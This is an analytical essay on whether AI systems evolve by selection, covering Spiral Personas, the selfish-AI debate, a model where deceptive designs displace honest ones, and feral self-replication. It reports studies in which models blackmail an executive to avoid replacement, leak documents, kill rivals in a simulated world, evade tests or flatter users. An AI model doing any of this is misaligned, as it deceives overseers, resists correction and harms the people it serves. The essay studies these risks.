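A persona can spread from one conversation to another without any change to a model's weights. Adele Lopez's *The Rise of Parasitic AI* (2025) describes the best-known case. In early 2025, and especially from April, people began posting on Reddit on behalf of chatbot characters that they said had "awakened", mostly on OpenAI's GPT-4o. The characters wrote at length about consciousness, AI rights and "the Spiral", a quasi-religious symbol, so Lopez named them Spiral Personas. Users shared "seeds", short prompts meant to bring out such a character in somebody else's chatbot. They also made "spores", files that describe a particular character so that it can continue in a new conversation or on another model. Lopez tried a few seeds on the newer ChatGPT 5, and about half of them worked.

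A seed is thus a means of reproducing a type of persona, and a spore is a backup of a single one. Users also defended the model itself. OpenAI retired GPT-4o on 7 August 2025 and restored it within days after its admirers campaigned for its return. Lopez calls this a successful tactic on the model's part, but people also campaign to save discontinued products, so the campaign alone does not show that the model organised anything.

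The evidence for this is thin. Lopez gathered cases by hand from public posts and found only a few transcripts, so it is usually impossible to tell how much the user contributed. *Le « spiralisme », cette croyance née autour des chatbots d'IA* (Loupia, 2026) reports that Lopez counted about 10,000 cases in 2025. Lopez puts ChatGPT's daily users at the time at around 190 million, or roughly 19,000 for every case. *A Religion With No Church* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that many of the accounts drew little or no engagement, which counts against the claim that the phenomenon is contagious.

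Later reports probably don't independently confirm Lopez's essay. TechRepublic's *What Is Spiralism?* cites findings from the organisation CivAI that users moved these personas to Gemini, DeepSeek, Grok and Claude, and that about 30 per cent of the personas CivAI tracked went on to organise a project, such as a community or a manifesto. But CivAI's *Parasitic AI* describes the search through Reddit in almost the same words as Lopez's essay, so the two probably describe the same investigation.

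It is also unclear how much of the resemblance between the personas comes from people copying them. Models might tend to produce this kind of character whenever a conversation turns to the chatbot's own nature. Lopez brought out similar behaviour in Gemma 3 4B, a small Google model whose training data ended in August 2024, before the wave began, so it could not have learned the behaviour from the posts of 2025. At least some of the resemblance therefore comes from tendencies that models share rather than from copying, whereas selection requires variants to inherit their differences.

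In *Mind Viruses*, Papadopoulos, Shah and colleagues (2026) used a simple evolutionary algorithm to breed messages that make an AI agent adopt an idea and pass it on. In one set-up, agents met briefly and then lost their conversation history, so an idea could last only if they wrote it into their files. Some ideas passed through many agents this way, but their content often changed. For example, a message about AI rights turned into a general resolve to treat other minds as real. Messages that told each agent to copy the text word for word lasted much better. Text can therefore be inherited accurately enough for selection to work on it, although here an algorithm chose which messages to keep.

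The evolved messages frequently mentioned consciousness, persistence and resonance, much like the Spiral posts. These themes were about as common in messages newly written by a language model, before any selection. Papadopoulos and colleagues found some signs that the themes help messages spread, but they attribute the themes' frequency mostly to the model that wrote the messages.

The spread was also easy to stop. A short warning in an agent's instructions made the agent almost immune, and some warned agents persuaded infected ones to delete the message. The same evolutionary method failed to produce a successful message on a simulated social network. The researchers also examined Moltbook, a real social network for AI agents, and found several attempts at spreading, but none was very successful.

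If something is evolving here, it may be the underlying pattern of information rather than the persona. Raymond Douglas argues in *Persona Parasitology* that this pattern is the replicator and the persona is more like a symptom. A persona's behavior could then serve the pattern, much as an ant infected by a fluke climbs a blade of grass for the fluke's benefit. The persona could be sincerely friendly while the text that produces it spreads by harming people, so its good intentions would not make it safe. Douglas expects the harm to depend on how a pattern spreads. A pattern that needs one person to keep talking for months should become fairly mild, because a user who ends up in hospital stops talking. A pattern that spreads by getting manifestos into the training data of future models only needs someone to post them, so it can do more damage.

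Douglas also says it would count against this view if the personas still appeared to share the same style and the same kind of user in late 2026, because selection on them would then probably be weak. Nobody appears to have tested this yet.

One commenter on Lopez's essay doubts that the comparison with parasites explains much. The commenter argues that people post these texts because they believe a conscious being needs their help, and that a theory that ignores their beliefs cannot predict which texts will spread. The commenter is right about prediction, but the argument does not rule out selection. Flowers evolved to attract bees even though bees visit them for their own reasons. To show that personas evolve, researchers would have to measure whether some seeds get copied more often than others and whether the personas they produce inherit the difference.

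Selection on personas could also conflict with a company's choice of models. Rainey reports an experiment with mixed communities of red and green bacteria, where the green ones grew faster. When the researchers picked communities at random to start each new round, only green bacteria remained after 35 rounds. Both colours survived when they picked the communities closest to an equal mix. Similarly, a persona that spreads well among users may still decline if the company withdraws the model that produces it most readily. Lopez noticed the phenomenon declining in August 2025 and thinks the retirement of GPT-4o was the likely cause, although new cases continued to appear and users had already moved some personas to other models.

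## Whether competition among AI systems is natural selection

When a company retires one model and builds its next from another, it chooses between variants, and the new model inherits much from the one it was built from. Competition among AI systems can therefore meet Lewontin's conditions for natural selection, although ordinary training, which edits a single set of weights in place, does not. Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety infers in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* that the most influential AI systems will probably be selfish. Critics agree that selection is taking place but compare it to dog breeding rather than to selection in the wild.

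### The argument for selfish AI

Hendrycks gets from Lewontin's conditions to selfish AI in six steps:

1. AI agents vary. They have different abilities and goals, and their users set them different limits.
2. New agents resemble earlier ones, because developers modify, copy or imitate what already works.
3. Some agents spread faster than others.
4. Natural selection therefore acts on AI agents.
5. Natural selection usually favours selfish behaviour. It favours altruism only in special circumstances, such as close kinship, which are unlikely to hold between AI systems and people.
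6. The most influential agents will therefore tend to be selfish, even if some developers build unselfish ones.

Step 2 is easy to satisfy, because even a model trained from scratch inherits data sets and designs that worked in earlier models. Imitation also satisfies it. After Internet Explorer lost most of its users, Microsoft replaced it with Edge, which now runs on the same underlying technology as Google's Chrome, so Chrome's design spread through a competitor's product.

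In step 5, an agent is "selfish" if it spreads its own information at the expense of others, whether or not it intends to. A cuckoo that lays its egg in another bird's nest is selfish in this sense, though it does not understand what it is doing.

Hendrycks expects such behaviour to spread through ordinary business. Suppose two companies use AI agents for marketing. One tells its agent never to break the law, and the other tells its agent not to get caught breaking it. The agents usually do the same things, but when an illegal shortcut is profitable and hard to detect, only the second agent takes it. Its company earns slightly more, and other companies copy the instructions. An agent could also spread by becoming hard to remove, since a company will hesitate to switch off a system that its daily operations depend on.

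The first four steps are hard to dispute, but they don't establish which traits will spread. Hendrycks's list of traits that would help an AI agent spread begins with being useful. Step 5 also relies on a very broad definition of selfishness. An AI agent that does someone's job and leaves that person unemployed often counts as selfish, even if it has no concept of a person. Tractors that replaced farm workers would count too, so the conclusion that successful AI systems will be selfish tells us little about whether they will resist human control. Hendrycks acknowledges in an appendix that selfishness in this sense need not involve self-preservation or power-seeking. An agent may spread its information best by giving resources to its offspring or by sacrificing itself for similar agents.

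### Wild populations and bred ones

Boudry and Friederich accept that AI systems may meet Lewontin's conditions, but they argue that these conditions cover processes too varied to support a prediction about selfishness. To show this, they use a framework from Godfrey-Smith's 2009 book *Darwinian Populations and Natural Selection*, which places each population in a "Darwinian space". Its dimensions include how accurately offspring copy their parents, whether small changes in design bring small changes in fitness, and how far success depends on an individual's own features rather than luck. Wild animals are a clear case of Darwinian evolution, while most computer viruses are a marginal one because they copy themselves without mutating.

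Boudry and Friederich add dimensions on which commercial AI differs from wild animals:

| | Wild rabbits | Dogs | Commercial AI models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where new variants come from | Random mutation and the mixing of parents' genes | The same, but breeders choose the parents | Mostly deliberate changes by engineers |
| Where inherited traits come from | Two parents | Two parents | Earlier models, including competitors' |
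| Size of a typical genetic or design change | Small | Small | Small or very large |
| What determines which variants reproduce | Survival and mating | Breeders' choices | Companies' choices, under pressure from customers and regulators |

They consider control of reproduction the most important difference. Breeders have often killed dogs that attacked people, or refused to breed from them, so in many breeds docility increased a dog's fitness. This selection met all of Lewontin's conditions but produced the opposite of what Hendrycks fears.

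Biologists usually call a population domesticated if people control which individuals reproduce, and Boudry and Friederich argue that AI systems fit this definition. Developers decided to build and release GPT-5, whereas natural selection would have required GPT-4 to make slightly different copies of itself that competed until one became GPT-5. Domesticated AI systems could still be dangerous. For example, an army could select them for killing efficiently, as people have bred some dogs to fight.

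Hendrycks anticipated this objection and finds the distinction between natural and artificial selection unhelpful, because the people who nominally choose an AI system often have little choice. A company that prefers a safer but less profitable agent may lose customers to one that does not. Boudry and Friederich reply that customers and regulators can make safety profitable. Airlines, for example, compete partly on their safety records, and flying became much safer despite intense competition. After the 1988 Lockerbie bombing exposed serious failures in Pan Am's security, costly legal settlements contributed to the airline's bankruptcy.

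But a plane crash is obvious, while a dangerous trait in an AI system may not be. Boudry and Friederich quote Darwin's remark that "Man can act only on external and visible characters", and it applies to their own comparison. A breeder can get rid of a dog that bites, but not one that would bite only in circumstances the breeder never sees. They acknowledge that engineers understand AI systems much less well than aircraft, and answer that breeders worked for millennia without understanding genetics, but those breeders also sometimes produced poisonous potatoes by accident.

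Boudry and Friederich concede that if AI systems went feral, meaning that they began to copy themselves without human supervision, many generations of competition would probably produce systems that seek dominance and resist being switched off.

### Whether only selfish systems deceive

An AI system that understood how people were selecting might hide the traits they were selecting against. Boudry and Friederich object that a system would hide its selfishness only if it was already selfish, so the argument assumes the selfishness it is supposed to explain. They are right that such hiding cannot be the origin of selfishness, but unselfish systems could also deceive. A system that cared about animals would have a reason to hide this concern if it expected its developers to train it away.

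A system can also mislead people without hiding any aim. Hendrycks points out that people reward an AI system for saying what they think is true. Suppose the people who rate a model's answers are wrong about 10 questions in 100. A model that answers every question truthfully earns a reward for 90 answers, while a model that tells the raters what they believe earns a reward for all 100. Training would favour telling people what they believe, even if neither model cared about its own survival.

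Boudry argues in *What Does AI Want?* that deceptive behavior by a language model would not be real deception. In biology, deception helps the deceiver survive or reproduce. A moth has no intentions, but the genes for its wing markings become more common because the markings fool birds. According to Boudry, a language model in use has nothing comparable at stake, because its future copies do not depend on how well it deceives anyone.

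If deception has to benefit the deceiver in this way, then it presupposes an interest by definition. But a flattering model resembles the moth more than Boudry allows. Although a single conversation doesn't affect which models spread, millions of them may. If customers stay with the model that flatters them, the company has a reason to build the next version from it, and flattery then becomes more common because it keeps customers.

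### Programs that design their successors

Boudry and Friederich also suggest that AI systems able to redesign themselves would not undergo blind selection, since they would choose the changes deliberately. The neuroscientist Kenneth Harris models a mixture of the two processes in *A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs*. Programs design their own successors, while people decide how much computing power each program's successors receive. That amount is the program's fitness. From one generation to the next,

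amount of a successor = amount of its parent × parent's fitness × probability that the parent designs this successor

If one unit of a program has a fitness of 6 and designs a certain successor half the time, the next generation contains 3 units of that successor.

A program may design something almost entirely unlike itself, so its present fitness can be a poor guide to how its line will grow. Suppose program A has a fitness of 3 but all its descendants have a fitness of 1, while program B has a fitness of 1 but all its descendants have a fitness of 2. After one generation, A's line has 3 units and B's has 1. After three generations, A's line still has 3 and B's has 4, and B's keeps doubling. Harris calls the long-run growth factor per generation a program's lineage exponent, which here is 1 for A and 2 for B. A descendant's lineage exponent can never be higher than its ancestor's, because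 the descendant's line is part of the ancestor's.

Harris shows that fitness need not rise over time when programs design their successors, although it does rise in a biological population without mutation, because the fitter types gain share. Suppose each generation contains only one program, which designs a successor slightly worse than itself. People can offer more computing power for better programs, but there is no better program to receive it, so fitness falls in every generation. A population can also pass through worse designs on the way to much better ones.

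Average fitness does approach the highest value that the possible designs can reach if two conditions hold. Fitness must have an upper limit, and every program must have at least some fixed chance, however small, of producing a "locked" copy, which produces only more copies of itself with the same fitness. Good designs then cannot disappear. Locked copies with a fitness of 8 multiply by 8 in every generation, so any group that multiplies more slowly makes up a shrinking share of the population. A company would create something like a lock if it always kept some copies of its old models running and never altered them.

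This is good news only if fitness measures what people want. Harris considers a case in which a program's fitness is the sum of its real capability and the extra computing power it obtains by deceiving the people who evaluate it. Take two designs that copy themselves exactly and start with equal shares:

| | Honest design | Deceptive design |
|---|---|---|
| Capability | 6 | 5 |
| Gain from deception | 0 | 3 |
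| Fitness | 6 | 8 |
| Share at the start | 50% | 50% |
| Share after one generation | 43% | 57% |
| Share after five generations | 19% | 81% |
| Share after ten generations | 5% | 95% |

The ratio of the deceptive design to the honest one grows by a factor of 8/6 in each generation, or about 17.8 over ten generations. Average fitness rises from 7 to 7.9, while average capability falls from 5.5 to 5.05. People controlled all the computing power throughout, and they used it to replace the honest design, which was more capable, with the deceptive one.

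Capability falls here only because no design combines a capability of 6 with deception worth 3. Such a design would have a fitness of 9 and displace the other two. Harris assumes that programs pass on capability and deceptiveness independently, so every combination can arise. With locking and an upper limit on fitness, selection then drives both capability and deception to their maximum.

The example doesn't support Boudry and Friederich's optimism about domestication, because the deceptive design spread without going feral. But it also shows how much the outcome depends on detection. If better checks cut the gain from deception from 3 to 1, the two designs tie. If evaluators catch deception often enough that the design loses 1 unit by deceiving, its fitness is 4, and it makes up less than 2 per cent of the population after ten generations. Boudry, in *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?*, argues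 that detection is already working, since AI companies retrain models that appear to deceive. Harris's model makes several simplifications. Its evaluators never learn from their mistakes, and its programs do not communicate, borrow code from one another or adjust their designs to what people do.

Harris suggests allocating computing power by performance on well-defined tasks instead of by human judgment. This would remove the advantage of fooling a human judge. But a program could still exploit flaws in the tasks, and searching harder would then only lead to the wrong behaviour sooner, as Lo and Zhao found with a mistaken target.

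High average fitness does not guarantee safety either. A population of almost entirely excellent programs could still contain one that causes a catastrophe, and that program would barely lower the average.

### When people do not control the copying

In April 2026, the biologists Viktor Müller and Eörs Szathmáry and the AI researcher Luc Steels published a paper in PNAS on what they call evolvable AI. The abstract, reproduced in The Living Library's *Evolvable AI threats of a new major transition in evolution*, distinguishes "breeder" scenarios, in which people set the criteria for fitness and control reproduction, from "ecosystem" scenarios, in which selection arises from an open environment. This is nearly the same as Boudry and Friederich's distinction between domesticated and feral populations. Quillette's *Why AI Is Not About to Go Feral* (2026) reports that both sides also think the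 debate about AI risk concentrates too much on whether machines will reach human-level intelligence, even though a virus can do great harm without any intelligence.

Self-copying computer programs are the best available evidence about the ecosystem scenario. Around 1990, the ecologist Thomas Ray built Tierra, a simulated world in which short programs compete for memory and processing time. Ray wrote an ancestor 80 instructions long that could copy itself, and random errors altered its descendants. Soon there were parasites that nobody had designed, programs of about 45 instructions that had lost the code for copying and used their neighbours' code instead. Boudry notes that Tierra also produced parasites of parasites, deception and arms races.

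An experimenter can also fail to control digital evolution. Lo and Zhao cite a 2020 collection of such cases by Joel Lehman and colleagues. In one, the computer scientist Charles Ofria wanted to stop a population of self-copying programs from evolving to copy faster. His system tested each new mutant in isolation and deleted it if it copied faster than its parent. The population sped up anyway, because programs had evolved that detected the test and stopped copying until it was over. Ofria then made the test resemble the programs' normal surroundings. Programs then evolved that copied faster only some of the time, at random, so some of them passed the test.

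These programs deceived Ofria the way a moth deceives a bird, without selfish intentions. They had inherited their behavior from ancestors that passed his test. Ofria chose which programs to delete, but the programs copied themselves, and every survivor had passed the test.

Müller, Steels and Szathmáry expect the same of any imperfect attempt to contain evolving AI. Suppose 100,000 copies of a program are running, and 100 of them have a change that hides them from a clean-up tool. The tool removes 99 per cent of the visible copies and none of the hidden ones. The hidden share rises from 0.1 per cent to 9 per cent, and a second clean-up raises it to 91 per cent. The two clean-ups have still cut the total from 100,000 to about 110, and that reduction lasts unless the survivors multiply again.

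Tierra and Ofria's experiment are weaker evidence about whether AI will ever reach this state. Their programs could copy themselves from the start, took up almost no space and ran for many generations. A large language model is an enormous file that needs expensive hardware, so it is much easier to notice and much slower to copy.

### How close is the ecosystem scenario?

Boudry responded to the paper with a letter to PNAS, "Domesticated, not feral". Müller, Steels and Szathmáry (2026) write in *Reply to Boudry* that he agrees uncontrolled evolution of AI would be a serious threat but calls their assessment of how close it is "overstated".

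One disagreement is about the Darwin Gödel Machine, the system of agents that rewrite their own code. The PNAS paper presents it as a step toward the ecosystem scenario. Boudry answers that the agents' success depends on their scores on two sets of programming problems that people chose, and that none of the agents reproduces by itself outside the experiment. This description seems right, but the agent that cheated by deleting a test's markers shows that the designers did not fully control what the test rewarded, even though they chose it.

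Another disagreement concerns open-weight models, which anyone with suitable hardware can download, modify and share. Müller, Steels and Szathmáry think that with so many people selecting for so many purposes, the result resembles an ecology more than husbandry. Boudry replies that nobody centrally planned the breeding of medieval dogs or crops either. Thousands of breeders with different tastes produced many different breeds, and Boudry argues that similar variety makes it less likely that all AI systems will converge on selfishness. This is a good answer to the claim that decentralised selection is blind. It is less reassuring about safety, because one breeder with bad intentions could start a dangerous line that does harm even if every other line stays docile.

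The biologists' strongest argument, made in the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research's *AI species evolving like organisms may soon emerge*, is that AI companies select for cognitive ability, which could help a system deceive people and escape their control. Farmers, by contrast, bred cows for milk and sheep for wool, and neither trait helps an animal escape. Boudry objects that chess programs have become far better than any grandmaster without becoming harder to control. That is true, but a chess program's ability is useful only for chess. An agent that can manage a company's servers has skills it would need to run copies of itself elsewhere. Boudry's point that ability does not create a motive to escape still applies to such an agent, but if the motive arose in some other way, the agent would be better able to act on it.

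Boudry thinks a desire for self-preservation must come from either deliberate programming or thousands of generations of blind selection. But that many generations might not be necessary. Bacteria often become resistant to an antibiotic by picking up genes from quite different bacteria that are already resistant. Open Forum's *The evolution of AI* reports the PNAS paper's suggestion that a language model could do something similar, by working out what it needs to replicate and survive and then finding code for it. A system that did this would already have to be trying to survive, at least in some minimal sense, so the suggestion explains fast progress better than it explains where the motive came from.

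Müller and colleagues also argue that people's breeding of AI systems can go wrong by itself, because people will have to judge increasingly complex systems by their behaviour and may miss rare but catastrophic failures. If a system fails catastrophically once in a million tasks, testing it on 100,000 tasks has about a 90 per cent chance of missing the failure. Boudry replies that dog breeders also judged animals by their outward traits. But a one-in-a-million failure in a dog would do little harm beyond the people nearby.

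Müller and colleagues argue that the threat is near, citing tests in which AI systems copied themselves without explicit prompting and exploited security flaws to make unauthorised copies. They add that this copying is not yet a result of evolution. The tests show that an agent can reproduce, but a lineage needs copies that last, vary and make further copies.

A commenter on *What Does AI Want?* put a similar argument to Boudry about the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face. The commenter says that the agents protected themselves and spread by creating many short-lived sandboxes, and concludes that the boundary between domesticated and feral AI has collapsed. The attack shows that agents can act for days in ways nobody authorised, but it does not show feral reproduction, because nothing in the commenter's account suggests that the agents' copies inherited changes that helped them spread.

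Boudry expects that some AI systems will eventually escape and become feral, through an accident or because somebody releases them. The remaining disagreement is largely about what would happen next. Boudry compares feral AI to computer viruses, which have been in an arms race with antivirus software for decades without causing a global catastrophe, and expects docile AI systems to hunt down the feral ones. Parasites rarely exterminate their hosts either. These comparisons are reasonable if the feral systems are about as capable as the defenders, but would be a poor guide if they were much more capable. Boudry acknowledges this when he discusses very fast self-improvement, which he considers implausible.

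Müller and colleagues argue that when the possible harm includes the collapse of society, governments should not wait for certainty. Boudry replies that precaution can also do harm, and blames opposition to nuclear power for tens of thousands of deaths from fossil-fuel pollution. But he supports their proposal to ban the release of self-replicating AI agents.

### Who decides whether another copy runs

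A ban needs a way to tell when a system has become capable of evolving by itself. Rana and Singh (2026), in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, propose assessing the whole system around a model, including its tools and memory, for five properties:

- It can make copies or start new instances by itself.
- Its prompts, memories, tools or code persist and pass to later versions.
- Something creates variation, for example by rewriting prompts or retraining.
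- Some variants do better than others, whether by test scores, market success or avoiding detection.
- It has access to the outside world, for example through a browser or rented servers.

An ordinary programming agent may have most of these properties. It keeps notes, rewrites its own tools and can use the internet, and its users keep the versions that work. But it usually can't start new instances that nobody asked for.

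Rana and Singh would require developers to keep records of each agent's lineage, as dog breeders keep pedigrees, and to be able to revoke every variant. They would also bar agents from obtaining cloud computing or deploying themselves without supervision. They call for measurable thresholds but give no numbers. One useful measure would be the average number of lasting copies an agent makes before somebody deletes it. If 100 agents and their descendants average 0.8 copies each, about 11 agents remain after ten generations, compared with about 620 if they average 1.2.

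The answer to who controls the copying is different in different places:

| System | What determines which copies run | Whose changes the copies inherit |
|---|---|---|
| A company's private model | The company's decisions | Its engineers' |
| An open-weight model | The decisions of anyone with suitable hardware | Those of anyone who modifies it |
| The Darwin Gödel Machine | Scores on tests that people chose | The agents' own |
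| An agent that pays for its own servers | Whether it can earn or steal enough | Its own, if it can edit its files or weights |
| Tierra | The programs' success at copying themselves | Random errors |

Boudry is right about the private model, and also about most open-weight models as long as people download them. Hendrycks's conclusion would be much more plausible for agents that pay for their own servers. The OpenLife agents failed to earn enough to cover their costs, which suggests that such agents could not yet support themselves honestly. Agents that stole computing power would not need to earn money, so how quickly people find and delete unauthorised copies matters more than how well agents earn.

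Much of the dispute therefore depends on whether any AI system can keep making copies after everyone responsible for it has tried to stop it, and whether those copies inherit changes that affect how well they spread. Where people do control the copying, it matters how well they can see the traits they are selecting. In the example from Harris's model, control over copying did not protect anyone from the deceptive design, because the people who allocated the computing power could not tell deception from capability.

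### Traits that nobody chose

People who choose to keep the animals they like best can change a breed over time without planning to. Darwin called this unconscious selection, and much of the competition among AI companies seems to fit that description.

Hendrycks gives a historical example. IBM's chess program Deep Blue, which beat the world champion in 1997, followed explicit rules that engineers could inspect. Developers have since moved to neural networks, which perform far better at most tasks but are much harder to understand. Companies wanted better performance, and AI became more opaque as a result, although nobody wanted it to.

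Flattery is a more recent example. Boudry describes today's AI systems as the opposite of selfish, and says that companies, regulators and consumers have pushed them to be obedient and helpful, to the point of being "sycophantic". It is unlikely that anyone intended to make them sycophantic. In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o within days because the model had become far too flattering. The company said that a new training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings had probably contributed. This is evidence about training on users' approval rather than about one company's model outcompeting another's, though companies want that approval largely because they compete for users.

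Müller, Steels and Szathmáry warn that even if AI companies select for docility, websites and apps that use the companies' models may select for engagement or for evading filters, and adversaries may select for skill at attacking others. Boudry replies that people would be breeding these traits for their own purposes, much as tobacco companies made cigarettes more addictive for profit. That is a good reason to blame those people, but it doesn't make the traits less likely to spread.

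Competition also creates pressure in the other direction. Boudry cites Will Rinehart's argument that it is making models better aligned, because companies need good alignment tools to release models quickly, and newer models score better on alignment tests. Better scores are encouraging, but unconscious selection would also produce them if models were only getting better at the tests.

OpenAI could correct the flattery quickly because many people saw it and complained. A tendency to hide mistakes in long programming tasks would bring fewer complaints, since most users would never find the mistakes, and some might prefer the model because it seemed to make so few.

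## Self-preservation in systems that did not evolve

In experiments published in 2025, some language models killed rivals for energy in a simulated world, and some threatened people in a fictional company to avoid being replaced. These results are hard to explain if natural selection is the only source of self-preservation, because no ancestor of these models survived by behaving this way.

Zador and LeCun argued in Scientific American in 2019, roughly, that evolution is the only source of a drive for self-preservation. They wrote that people confuse intelligence with a drive to dominate because the two went together in our primate ancestors. In their view, intelligence is a tool, like horns, and does not supply a reason to use it. For example, male elephants often fight for dominance, while female Asian elephants live in close groups without clear hierarchies. They concluded that machine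 intelligence can serve whatever goals people set, because AI systems did not evolve.

The elephant example supports the claim about dominance better than the claim about survival, since elephants of both sexes avoid being killed. Boudry addresses survival more directly in *Why HAL 9000 Was Afraid to Die and Real AIs Aren’t*, published by Human Progress. Animals try to stay alive because survival usually leads to more offspring. The exceptions are consistent with this explanation, such as the honeybee that dies when it stings and the male praying mantis that the female may eat right after mating.

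Natural selection explains self-preservation in animals well. A conclusion about machines also requires the premise that only selection can produce self-preservation, but there are at least three other possible sources.

### Imitation, planning and reward

A language model learns to continue text written by evolved beings, who fear death and often write about it. *In Search of Machine Normativity* (Anagnou and Salge, 2026) says that a model can acquire an "emulated stake" from this text. It acts as though something mattered to it because the people in the text acted that way. This "statistical shadow of human behaviour" may appear where it serves no purpose.

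Their clearest example is conformity. In Solomon Asch's experiments in the 1950s, people often agreed with a group's plainly wrong answer, partly because they cared what the group thought of them. Researchers later gave language models questions the models could answer correctly, along with wrong answers from imaginary participants. The models often switched to the wrong answer, although the participants were only text and could not think badly of anyone. Training the models to follow instructions sharply reduced the effect in two model families, which suggests that it came from pretraining.

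Planning could also lead to self-preservation, according to the thesis of instrumental convergence. Omohundro argued in *The Basic AI Drives* (2007) that advanced AI systems of any design will tend to protect themselves unless somebody counteracts the tendency. *The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence* (2016) illustrates the argument with a robot whose goal is to play good chess. The robot has a reason to stay on because it cannot play chess when it is off.

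Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, argued more generally that an agent with a goal that extends into the future can usually do more for that goal if it still exists, even if it places no value on survival itself. Bostrom avoids the word "drive" for this reason, since most people have good reasons to file a tax return without having a drive to file one. Bostrom also expects software that can copy itself to care more about preserving its goal than about preserving a particular machine. Such an agent might readily accept a shutdown if its successor had the same goal.

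The philosopher Dmitri Gallow disputes the step from what would be useful to what an agent will pursue. A billion dollars would help most people with their aims, but few people try to become billionaires, because the attempt would cost too much and probably fail. Gallow, in *Instrumental Divergence*, asks what a perfectly rational agent would do if its desires came at random from the space of all possible desires. One can picture this by giving every possible outcome a random score:

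1. In a choice between two acts, the agent is as likely to prefer one as the other, even if only one of them keeps it running.
2. With three or more acts, certainty matters. An act that could lead to any of four outcomes gets an average of four random scores. Averages are seldom extreme, so this act is seldom the best on the list, or the worst.
3. An act with a more certain result is therefore somewhat more likely to come out best. In Gallow's illustration with three acts, the agent chooses them with probabilities of about 38, 33 and 29 per cent.

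This bias toward certainty does not always favour survival, because an agent that keeps operating may do unpredictable things. Gallow also finds biases toward keeping one's present desires and toward keeping more choices open, but no general bias toward staying alive.

Gallow's result undermines confident predictions about an AI system whose goals are completely unknown. It is a weaker objection to the prediction about the chess robot, whose known goal gives it a reason to stay on. Gallow also accepts only for the sake of argument that desires are random, and thinks it is fair to object that training an agent for a task makes it more likely to want to do that task.

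Reward during training could produce self-preservation even if the model never thinks about survival. *The Logic of Machine Self-Preservation* (2026) suggests that training a model to complete tasks may also teach it to work around obstacles, including some of its instructions. A shutdown in the middle of a task would be one such obstacle.

These sources make different predictions:

| Source | When the model should protect itself | What should weaken the behaviour |
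|---|---|---|
| Imitation of human text | When its situation resembles stories about a fight for survival, even if it has no task | A different framing or character, or different training texts |
| Planning toward a goal | When a shutdown would leave its goal unachieved | Having no goal, or a successor with the same goal |
| Reward for finishing tasks | When a shutdown would interrupt a task like those in training | Training that rewards it for stopping when told to |

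The sources can also combine. Omohundro's argument is in the text that models learn from, so a model could imitate someone who reasons about survival as a means to a goal.

### Starving agents on a grid

Two of the OpenLife researchers, Masumori and Ikegami (2025), had earlier looked for survival behaviour in a simulated world. The world in *Do Large Language Model Agents Exhibit a Survival Instinct?* was based on Sugarscape, a 1990s simulation in which simple agents compete for resources. Agents lived on a 30-by-30 grid. At each step, an agent used 2 units of energy to move, 1 to stay put or 150 to reproduce, and it gained 50 if it reached a square with food. Agents could also send messages, give energy to a neighbour, or kill a neighbour and take its energy. An agent that ran out of energy died.

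Masumori and Ikegami tested eight models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. The basic prompt explained the rules without telling the agents to survive or giving them any other goal. But it was hardly neutral, because it warned the agents that they could "die", listed each agent's parent and descendants, and asked for their "thoughts and feelings".

When food was plentiful, agents running on GPT-4o mini reproduced so often that their population grew exponentially. Masumori and Ikegami take this as a sign of an intrinsic reproductive drive. But the prompt listed reproduction as one of six possible actions, so an agent that chose at random would also have tried it about once every six steps.

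In the starvation test, two agents started next to each other with 20 units of energy each and no food anywhere. In a separate test, the researchers told an agent to collect treasure to the north within 20 steps, and warned it that it would have to cross poison and would die soon after stepping on the poison. The table gives the results as percentages of trials.

| Model | Attacked the other agent | Shared energy | Attacked when told it was a game | Followed the instruction to cross poison |
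|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 83.3 | 0 | 16.7 | 33.3 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0 | 0 | 0 | 33.3 |
| GPT-4.1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 100 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 0 | 0 | 0 | 33.3 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0 | 16.7 | 0 | 100 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 0 | 83.3 | 0 | 33.3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 50 | 0 | 50 | 100 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 50 | 0 | 0 | 83.3 |

Masumori and Ikegami do not state the number of trials, but the percentages and standard deviations imply six per condition. GPT-4o therefore attacked in five of six trials, but in only one of six after the researchers added a sentence saying that it was a player in a simulation game. If the sentence had no effect, a gap at least this large would occur by chance about 8 per cent of the time.

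Masumori and Ikegami see the drop as a sign that GPT-4o had a survival instinct and was not just playing a game. Yet five of the eight models never attacked, and Claude 3.5 Haiku usually gave energy away. Planning does not explain the attacks well, because the agents had no assigned goal that surviving would help them achieve. Imitation fits the results better, because people write about both killing for food and sharing a last meal, and a sentence about a game changes the kind of text that the model is continuing. But because imitation could explain both killing and sharing, it predicts little until researchers work out which texts a model is drawing on.

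The poison test is ambiguous too. When the path was safe, every model except GPT-4o mini always followed the instruction. When the path led through poison, four models followed it in only a third of trials. Their refusals may reflect self-preservation, or a prediction that the agent would die before reaching the treasure, in which case crossing the poison would not have completed the task. Three of the more capable models crossed every time. If self-preservation came from skill at planning, those models should have been the most cautious, although they may just have been better at following instructions.

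Developers have since replaced all eight models with much more capable ones, so these percentages are not a guide to current systems. Anagnou and Salge think the results reflect something like a stake in survival that the models learned because human writing usually treats death as bad. They distinguish this from a biological survival instinct, which is an evolved response that keeps an organism alive.

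If models had a constant drive to survive, it should appear even when nothing threatens them. *What Do LLM Agents Do When Left Alone?* (2025) describes 18 runs in which agents had no task. No agent tried to continue beyond its session, asked for more capabilities or complained about its interrupted existence. This result is consistent with explaining self-preservation as either imitation or planning, since the agents had no story about death to continue and no goal to pursue.

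### An assistant that faces replacement

Anthropic's *Agentic Misalignment*, published in 2025, examined 16 models in a more realistic setting and varied the threat and the goal separately. Each model managed email for a fictional company. In one scenario, it learned that an executive was about to replace it and was having an affair, which made blackmail possible. In another, it could leak confidential documents to a supposed competitor that shared its goal. The table shows how often five of the models blackmailed the executive and how often they leaked the documents, as percentages of 100 attempts.

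| Model | Blackmail, with a threat and a conflicting goal | Blackmail, with a threat only | Leak, with a conflicting goal only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | 96 | 86 | 57 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 95 | 78 | 100 |
| GPT-4.1 | 80 | 0 | 99 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 79 | 25 | 17 |
| GPT-4o | 15 | 0 | 6 |

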